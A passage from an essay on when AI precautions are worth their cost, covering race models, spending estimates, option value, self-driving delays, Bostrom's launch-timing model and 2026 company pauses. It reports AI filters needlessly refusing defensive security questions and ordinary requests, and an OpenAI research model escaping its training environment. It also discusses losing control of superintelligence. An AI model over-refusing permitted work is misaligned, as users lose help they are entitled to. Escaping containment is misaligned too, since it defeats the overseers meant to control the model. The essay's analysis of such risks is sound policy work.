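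We can see the effect with some invented numbers. Deploying costs $10 billion, the prize is $100 billion, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $1 trillion. The expected results for one rival, in billions of dollars, are:

- Deploy first: (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 1,000) − 10 = −460
- Let the other deploy first: −(0.5 × 1,000) = −500

Both results are large losses, but deploying first is better by $40 billion. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the losses would be $4,960 billion and $5,000 billion, and the difference would still be $40 billion. The catastrophe's cost doesn't affect the choice because a rival that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which neither side suffers the catastrophe as long as both wait, so a more destructive war makes each side less willing to strike first.

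A company that believes its own system is safer than its rival's will see deploying first as a way to protect the world. The worse the possible catastrophe, the stronger its motive to hurry, and both rivals may reason this way.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the other side will deploy if the first one waits. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan cites, rivals choose before the race has begun, and both can stay cautious if the expected damage from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. A joint precaution can therefore remove a lot of risk even when the same precaution by one company removes none. Anthropic acted alone when it held Claude back in 2022, and OpenAI started the race within months.

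### How much would be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what it would be worth paying to make AI less likely to cause human extinction. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies will pay to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

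His main estimate rests on these assumptions:

- There is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, and the danger comes once, in about ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Only people alive today count, so the loss of future generations adds nothing.

With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If we also counted a future population as large as today's, the best spending level would rise to 29.5% of GDP.

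Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of a life and the time remaining. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the remaining third, it was almost always zero.

The best policy is to spend nothing when even the first dollar returns less than a dollar of expected benefit. Under Jones's main assumptions, the first dollar returns roughly $3. It would return only 60 cents if spending were five times less effective, or about 30 cents if the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, so in either case the best policy would be to spend nothing.

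The calculation is a good reason to take large safety budgets seriously, but its least supported number is how effective the spending would be. Jones had no measurements of this, so he assumed a wide range and treated every value in it as equally likely. Project Glasswing shows how quickly effectiveness can fall, because once repairs had fallen behind, paying to find more flaws would have done little good.

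We also can't use the 8.1% average as a budget when we don't know which of the millions of simulations resembles the real world, because it averages the best answers for each simulation separately. Jones estimates the value of spending on protection, not of restricting AI. A government could use his numbers to justify a large research programme, but to justify withholding a model it would also have to count what users lose.

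### Precautions that create risks of their own

Some precautions can do worse than waste money, because they create new dangers. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives several examples. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but delays drugs that would have saved some patients. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Banning genetically modified food may prevent ecological damage but keep healthier crops from people in poor countries. In each case, "better safe than sorry" could support either choice.

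The value of e must therefore be a net figure. If a filter removes 5% of the risk of an engineered pandemic but slows vaccine research enough to add 1%, then e is 4%. If the filter adds more risk than it removes, e is negative, and a larger possible loss makes the precaution worse. Models that refused to help students defend their computer systems may have had this effect, since attackers could use other models.

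The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group that favours stronger regulation, replies that the risks on the two sides are often very unequal. Its *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy instead of drilling offshore oil wells, which avoids a possible catastrophe and creates no appreciable risk. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats any side effect as a reason to do nothing. But Sunstein's narrower objection is that people must look at both sides before they can know whether the risks are equal.

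His example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how much the case for a measure can depend on its effectiveness. Lowering the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. At $10 million per life, the annual benefit would have been between $50 million and $1.12 billion, so people who agreed that arsenic is poisonous and agreed on the value of a life could still disagree about the rule.

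Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger might justify controls. By that standard, the evidence about GPT-2 in February 2019 supported more study, and the evidence about Mythos Preview supported controls.

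### Very small chances of very large losses

Under the formula, a precaution that will almost certainly do nothing can still be worth taking if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives, and we value each life at $10 million. A measure with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would then be worth $10 billion. If its chance were one in a trillion, it would be worth only $10 million. Nobody can estimate such small chances well enough to tell the two cases apart.

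The same measure might also have an equally small chance of causing the catastrophe, for instance by slowing the most careful developer. The two possibilities would then cancel out, and the huge loss would give no reason for or against the measure.

This problem is especially serious for longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future should weigh very heavily in decisions today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that one of the main arguments for longtermism implies we should reduce the risk of extinction even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on longtermism, but they also think governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's estimate supports this second point, because it gives future generations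 no weight.

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Anyone who accepts those figures can't dismiss the risk as remote, but a particular precaution may still have a tiny chance of helping. If the risk is 5% and a rule removes a millionth of it, the rule has a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing the catastrophe.

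### Keeping the choice open

The formula treats the decision as a single choice, made with whatever we know today. In practice we can often wait, learn more and choose again, unless our first choice was permanent. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the idea to study the development of wild land. Because development is permanent, and people may later learn that the land was worth more untouched, it makes sense to develop less than today's average estimates would suggest.

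Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applies this argument to regulation. He argues that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. The 1976 proposal to make and store swine flu vaccine was an option of this kind, as was OpenAI's decision not to publish GPT-2's weights at once.

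The same reasoning favours waiting when the precaution itself is irreversible. Suppose a proposed AI rule addresses a danger that has a 30% chance of being real. The rule brings a net benefit of $50 billion if the danger is real and wastes $10 billion over its lifetime if it isn't. Legislators will learn in a year whether the danger is real, and waiting until then would reduce the benefit to $45 billion. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

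| Choice | If the danger is real (30%) | If it isn't (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent rule now | +50 | −10 | +8 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +45 | 0 | +13.5 |
| Pass a rule now that is easy to repeal after a year | +50 | −1 | +14.3 |

Passing the permanent rule is better than never acting, but waiting is better still. If legislators can repeal the rule at little cost, they should act at once. Even the permanent rule would be better than waiting if a year's delay lost $25 billion of protection instead of $5 billion, because waiting would then be worth only $7.5 billion on average.

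Uncertainty doesn't always favour caution, even when people expect to learn more. Tan cites a 2000 paper by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich for the view that deep uncertainty about a catastrophe justifies strong precautions, but their result is more limited. People who expect better information have a reason to hold back until it arrives, but they also have a reason to take more risk now, because they will be able to correct their course. Which effect is stronger depends on how people feel about risk.

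### Adopting AI slowly while society learns

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply option value to the spread of AI through an economy. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some industries that have adopted it won't be able to switch back, and the damage will grow with the technology's power.

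Society doesn't know at first whether the technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one slightly lowers the chance that it will. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and assume that if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. An industry should switch to the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The least dangerous industries therefore switch first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up.

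In their worked example, half of the industries that adopt the new technology can't switch back after a disaster, and the annual damage in each industry is between one and five times its output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, it should take about 40 years to reach every industry, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its possible damage also grows faster.

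The second figure depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so $104 next year is worth $100 today. A stream of losses that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year is then worth about $71 today. If it grows by 3.8%, it is worth $500, because the growth almost cancels the discounting. The result also reverses in industries where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit. In those industries, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The 40 and 60 years therefore illustrate a principle and are not forecasts or targets.

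In the model, companies also adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they might do to others. A tax tailored to each industry would correct this, but regulators rarely know enough to set one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule could also improve on having no regulation. It would let low-risk industries choose freely and keep the most dangerous ones from using the technology until it has proved fairly safe. A single tax on everyone can slow adoption but can't change which industries go first, which is an argument for narrow precautions over broad ones.

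Their case for going slowly assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which they admit is a simplification. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and often reaches the opposite conclusion.

Suppose an AI system brings $1 billion of benefits a year but has a 30% chance of causing $4 billion of damage a year. In the first year, using it everywhere loses $0.2 billion on average ($1 billion minus 30% of $4 billion). But by the end of that year everyone knows whether it is harmful, and they stop using it if it is. There is a 70% chance that it is harmless, in which case they gain another $1 billion in the second year. Over the two years they gain $0.5 billion on average, so it is worth accepting the early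 loss to find out. If they couldn't stop using the system, they would do better never to start.

Gans's argument suits harms that people can notice, survive and reverse, but not a danger whose first clear sign might be the catastrophe itself, or a model whose weights anyone can copy. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits dangers that show up in tests, as Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits did before Anthropic announced the model. But some problems are hard to see without users. Many of the needless refusals by Fable 5's filters became apparent only after its release, and Anthropic probably learned more about them from a week of complaints than it would have by waiting longer to release the model.

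## How long a delay is worth its cost

Self-driving cars fit Gans's assumption well, because engineers find many of the cars' faults only by driving them on real roads. Keeping the cars off the road until they are nearly perfect therefore slows their improvement, and in the meantime people die in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

### Waiting for near-perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated these costs in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). More than 37,000 people had died on American roads the year before. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the study and compares two scenarios.

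| | Early release | Waiting for near-perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | about 90% safer |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers switch to the new cars faster after a delay. Cars that were 10% safer and drove a tenth of all miles would prevent only about 1% of deaths, or some 370 a year. Most of the benefit of an early release comes later, because cars released in 2020 improve with experience until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and they take over most driving a decade sooner than they would after a delay.

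Kalra and Groves ran 500 such scenarios, varying how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved and how safe ordinary cars became. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their results. Under nearly all conditions, releasing cars that were 10% safer saved more lives in the short term than waiting for cars that were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, it saved more lives under every combination they tried.

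That result is less surprising than it sounds, because even the early cars were safer than the average driver. Waiting could save more lives only if early release slowed later progress. Kalra thought it might, because a public backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt". She concluded that the best release date probably lay between the two extremes. RAND also notes that nobody had an accepted way to tell whether a car was 10% safer before people used it widely. It adds that Kalra's husband ran a robotics company developing self-driving vehicles.

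### What driverless taxis have shown

Nobody could buy such a car in 2020. Instead, companies such as Waymo began running driverless taxis in a few American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had been in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while average drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer injury crashes than those drivers would have had, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. At that rate, a rule that left the next 100 million miles to human drivers would cause about 310 more injury crashes.

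Those are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars with police records of human crashes. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

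Waymo's cars therefore seem to have come close to the 75% to 90% improvement that RAND's stricter policies required, at least for injuries and in the cities where they operate. They did so without the mass release of slightly safer cars that RAND's early scenario relied on. This weakens the case for selling a car as soon as it is safer than the average driver. But further delay would now do more harm, because the cars kept off the road are much safer than the drivers they would replace.

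### A rule for when to stop waiting

A crash kills a few people at most, and engineers can correct the software afterwards. But some researchers fear that nobody could correct a mistake in the launch of superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. It might kill everyone if its developers lost control of it, but if they succeeded, it might cure most diseases and protect people from other catastrophes. A delay gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to the dangers that superintelligence could remove.

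A simple model weighs these effects. Let x be the chance that launching today would end in catastrophe. Safety research lowers x by a fraction s each year, and each year of waiting carries a chance h that some other disaster strikes first. Waiting one more year has two effects:

- The launch risk falls by s × x.
- There is a chance h of losing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − x, which is a loss of h × (1 − x).

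It makes sense to wait as long as the first number is larger than the second. The best moment to launch is when they are equal, which happens when

x = h / (h + s)

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a 2021 model by Binder. In Binder's example, safety research lowers the risk that a launch kills everyone by 10% a year, and humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of going extinct for other reasons. The acceptable launch risk is then 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. If the risk today were 20%, humanity should wait about 30 years for it to fall that far.

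Now suppose we care only about people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, so each has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. With 2.5% in place of 0.1%, the acceptable risk is 0.025 / 0.125, or 20%. At a launch risk of 20%, another year of research would lower the risk by two percentage points, but the chance of dying during that year would cancel out that benefit, so there would be no reason to wait.

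The two calculations assume the same technology and the same speed of safety research, but they differ in whose loss they count. The first leaves out deaths from old age because humanity survives them, while the second counts each one as the loss of everything that person could have gained from superintelligence. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by 30 years about when to launch it.

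The rule also gives no value to the years people live before launch, because it maximises only the chance of reaching a successful one. Counting those years makes little difference if success would bring extremely long lives. With the lifespans that Bostrom assumes, counting them lowers the acceptable risk from 20% to about 19%.

### Bostrom's case for launching fairly soon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a subject of serious study, and his earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. His 2026 paper deliberately considers only people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he rejects the usual comparison of launching superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

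His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

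(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the launch would increase life expectancy only if x were below 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

Bostrom next asks how long people should postpone a launch while research makes it safer. The table applies his formula to a case where launching today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone.

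| Fall in launch risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, people gain too little by waiting. In the first row, a year's research lowers the risk by one percentage point, but the harm from deaths during that year is equivalent to about 1.25 points of risk. When progress is very fast, the launch soon becomes safe enough that a long wait is unnecessary. The longest delays are optimal at intermediate rates of progress. If the launch is almost certain to kill everyone and research can't make it safer, however, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

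Bostrom tries many other assumptions. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they wait for it, the best delay in the 10% row rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. It also rises if people care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth. For example, few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even though on average they would lose nothing. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor shortens the delay, because they have less to lose and many of them can't wait long.

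Better medicine could change the answer much more. If we expected treatments developed without superintelligence to slow ageing by 90% within five years, we could wait 50 years for a safer launch. Bostrom estimates that the risk of dying during that wait would be lower than the risk of dying in ten years at today's death rates. Anyone who wants a long delay therefore has a good reason to support research on ageing.

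### The best time to pause

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady rate. Until superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which findings will still apply. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress over the following weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for roughly a year, and slower progress after that.

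He therefore recommends pausing after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is worth speeding up the earlier work to begin this productive period sooner.

When he adds safety tests to the model, developers do better by deciding in advance how they will respond to the results than by fixing a launch date. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. His imagined tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that might be acceptable, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

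Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Companies may move the work to countries with weaker rules, or governments may exempt their armed forces and carry on in secret. Chips and training methods may keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and people would never get the benefits.

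These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom worries least about a pause by the leading company, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the company's lead, which he puts at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. A worldwide ban could stop companies from moving elsewhere, but it would be the hardest to end. He thinks the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

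His warnings are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, so we can't judge from them whether a particular pause would do more harm than good. Some would also apply to the pause he favours. For example, a company that has just built the most valuable product in history will be under great pressure to release it.

### Objections to the model

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views on AI, was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. His main objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and promises to consider them in later work, but Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste without taking responsibility for it.

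The omission matters a great deal, since counting only living people raised the acceptable risk in the stopping rule from 1% to 20%.

In online discussions of the paper, Bostrom has replied that he considers this one part of a fuller moral view, not the correct view all things considered, and that he thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He has also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. That is true, but someone can care less about future people than about living ones and still think it matters a great deal whether any exist.

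Häggström also doubts that living people want what the model assumes. He expects that most would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. They may care about their grandchildren, or about humanity's survival, more than about living longer themselves. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old would accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren while the young would accept more haste for the sake of their grandparents. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

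Häggström's best objection concerns consent, which the paper doesn't mention. A surgeon needs the patient's permission for a risky operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström concedes that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

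Other readers objected to how the model treats the distribution of deaths. In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass his first test, since 4% of 1,400 is 56 years, which is more than 40. Almost everyone would call that an atrocity. The formula scores it the same as a 96% chance of killing everyone, though the second is arguably worse because there might be nobody left to rebuild.

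Bostrom answered that the test shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing part of the population might be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the average result were the same. Both replies are fair, and they mean nobody should quote the 97% as an estimate of how much risk people ought to accept.

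The later models have the same weakness in a milder form. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the recommended launch still has a 32% chance of killing everyone. The models are more useful for showing how the best delay changes with the speed of safety research than for deciding what risk is tolerable.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress

Bostrom's table is a useful guide only if we know how fast safety research lowers the risk, and nobody has measured that. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks what a government can promise before it knows this rate. One promise is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month, for example about 1%. The other is a deadline that lets no stage of AI progress arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, to stop a rival from taking the lead.

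Gan's scenario begins with AI that can do all software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements.

We can check in four steps whether a company could keep both promises:

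1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers must therefore halve the danger almost six times.
2. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months. The whole task would take about 17 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months in total, which is the original 18 plus 12.
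4. The company can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 / 30).

In practice it would have to be somewhat more productive, because the company also needs computing power to develop its models. Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the original development schedule. The company's computing power doubles every six months, which reduces the disadvantage of starting late. After a year it has four times as much, so it can do work that would have taken half of its computers a year earlier with only an eighth of them, and use the rest for more safety research.

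This plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% if safety research is about 21% more productive than the bare minimum. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years and get nothing in the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another version of the plan needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years.

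If safety research is less productive than the minimum, a government has to break one of its promises, so it should find out how productive the research is before it makes them. A ceiling is also hard to enforce, because no assessor has an established way to measure the monthly risk of catastrophe. A rule about how a company uses its computers would be easier to check, but it would fix the length of the delay without guaranteeing any level of safety.

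The model leaves out how rivals respond. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes their responses in much the same scenario. Three racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule made them all devote the same smaller share of computing power to making AI more capable, the best pace for the group would be 69 months, with a risk of about 4%. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly follow.

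In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, although the audits could still lower the risk. The 69-month figure comes from the same invented scenario and counts only what the companies themselves stand to gain or lose, so it isn't a suitable target.

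### The delays of 2026

The delays companies have chosen are much shorter than those in the models. On 18 August 2026, about a month after the Hugging Face intrusion came to light, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second, broader pause. After a research model escaped its training environment on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

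The September pause responded to a specific failure and lasted only eleven days, so it had little risk of becoming permanent. A precaution taken after an incident can stop it from getting worse or happening again, but it gives researchers no extra time to prepare for the first incident.

Anthropic delayed training its next model before anything had gone wrong. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had postponed the model's pretraining until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's explanation. He said Anthropic had raised its standards for the next generation of models and needed at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft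 and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay will probably make much less difference to the world as a whole. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the six weeks. Progress is also hard to slow within a single company. In Gan's racing model, a company that halves the share of its computing power devoted to more capable AI finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

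The delay gives everyone else two or three days, which is too little time for governments, hospitals and software maintainers to do much. The public also gives up very little, since the benefits of more capable AI arrive only that much later. Anthropic gives up the most, losing up to six weeks relative to its competitors. In return it gets six weeks to improve the security and alignment of a model it has not yet begun to train. The delay is therefore worthwhile for the public if Anthropic uses the time well, and nearly worthless otherwise. Outsiders can judge this only if the company publishes what it improved.

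Amodei announced a second measure in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. This is closer to the pause that Bostrom recommends, because researchers will have the finished model to study. But in his scenarios the period of fastest safety progress lasts weeks or months, so two weeks may cover only the beginning. Bostrom notes that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A fixed wait will add little safety unless Anthropic extends it when the tests go badly.

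## Which preparations stay cheap and which become expensive

Anthropic's 14-day wait is about as cheap as a precaution can be. It affects only the company's own research, it ends by itself, and Anthropic can drop it at any time. A law imposing the same wait on every developer would cost more, and legislators would have to pass another law to end it. Precautions come in four kinds, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

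1. Building knowledge and capacity, such as training inspectors, testing models, or making a vaccine and storing it.
2. Promises that take effect at a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance. A company might promise to stop developing a model if tests show that it can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself.
3. Restrictions that are easy to reverse, such as a filter or a delayed release.
4. Duties and bans that are hard to reverse, because ending them takes a new law or because their effects are permanent.

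The order has exceptions. OpenAI's monitoring builds knowledge, but it probably costs more than the GPT-2 delay did. A promise can also require nothing for years and then become a restriction when its trigger occurs.

### What makes a precaution expensive

A precaution does much more harm when it stops people from using something. If a filter wrongly blocks a question, the person who asked it goes without the answer. A government that wrongly adds a model to a register makes the developer fill in some forms, but everyone can still use the model. The harm also grows with the number of people affected. The EU's duties for general-purpose models fall on a few developers, while Fable 5's filters applied to everyone who used the model.

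A rule with a vague target costs more to follow because people also avoid things it only might cover. Most companies could tell at once that the EU's ban on "nudification" systems didn't concern them. But companies preparing for the high-risk duties had to do so without the guidance meant to clarify whether those duties applied to them.

A precaution with no end date lasts until somebody works to remove it, as American food companies found with irradiation. A company that restricts itself alone loses business to its rivals, and the public gains little if those rivals sell the same thing. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and for common standards among developers. A law would spread the burden more evenly, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

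### Why some preparations have to start before the evidence

Lead time is how long it takes to get a precaution ready. Suppose a government wants a body that can test AI models for a dangerous skill, and recruiting the staff and building the laboratories will take three years. The government waits to start until it has convincing evidence that the skill is coming. If there is a 10% chance that the skill arrives less than three years after that evidence, the government has a 10% chance of being unprepared.

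A filter has a much shorter lead time. If a company can switch one on within a month, and the 10% chance is spread evenly over the three years, the chance that the skill arrives during that month is only about 0.3%. The table adds some invented costs and an assumed $5 billion of damage from being unprepared in either case.

| | Evaluation body | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 3 years | 1 month |
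| Chance of being unprepared after waiting for evidence | 10% | about 0.3% |
| Expected loss from waiting | $500 million | about $14 million |
| Cost of having it three years early | $300 million | $6 billion |

The government should start building the evaluation body before it has evidence, and the company should leave the filter off until the evidence arrives. But the company can wait only if the filter has already been built and someone can tell when to switch it on. Early spending on capacity therefore makes it safer to postpone decisions about restrictions.

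If the first convincing evidence of a dangerous skill is the skill itself, a government that waits for that evidence will always be three years late. Gathering evidence also takes time. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models increased biological risks, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Three years is a realistic figure for public institutions, since the AI Act's standard on quality management took about that long. Sarma and colleagues argue that a government can wait for layoffs before it pays extra unemployment benefits, but it needs years of legislative and administrative work to set up the system that pays them.

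Some projects take too long to be worth starting. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that plans should usually produce results before AI transforms society, because the transformation would probably disrupt any that take longer. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own proposals will not be ready in time if AI advances as fast as some company leaders expect. They advise starting immediately on whatever can be done quickly.

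Rushing precautions also disrupts research. OpenAI had to suspend research after the Hugging Face intrusion, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It was moving safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, which suggests that the rush had interrupted some of that work too. Building the same protections in the spring would have taken about the same amount of engineering, but most researchers could have kept working in the meantime.

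### Preparations that pay off on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether they depend on when very capable AI arrives. The experts, tests and monitoring they recommend, along with forums where countries can coordinate, are "robust-across-scenarios" investments. These should keep their value even if AI develops in an unexpected direction, because they don't depend on one kind of technology. Clark's proposal that governments monitor AI belongs in the same group.

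"Timeline-contingent" strategies make sense only if a particular forecast is right. Strict near-term safety requirements rely on a forecast that dangerous AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to job losses relies on a forecast that it is further off. Sarma and colleagues ask governments to say openly which forecast such a policy depends on and to review the policy as evidence comes in, but they don't reject these policies.

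This sorting shows which preparations will still be useful if the forecast is wrong, but not how much to spend on them. Some preparations also become outdated quickly. In 2020 researchers introduced MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPT-3, then the best-known model, scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and the test could no longer separate the leading models well. A government that buys a set of tests in advance may find them useless when it needs them, so it should pay for people who can keep writing new ones.

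The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to check the estimates against. If they are right, a restriction based on such an estimate has no sound basis, whereas better protection for a hospital's computers is useful against human hackers too. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they also object that keeping powerful models in a few hands concentrates power and is a fragile defence.

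Resilience has since gained support in Washington's policy debates. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that it should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

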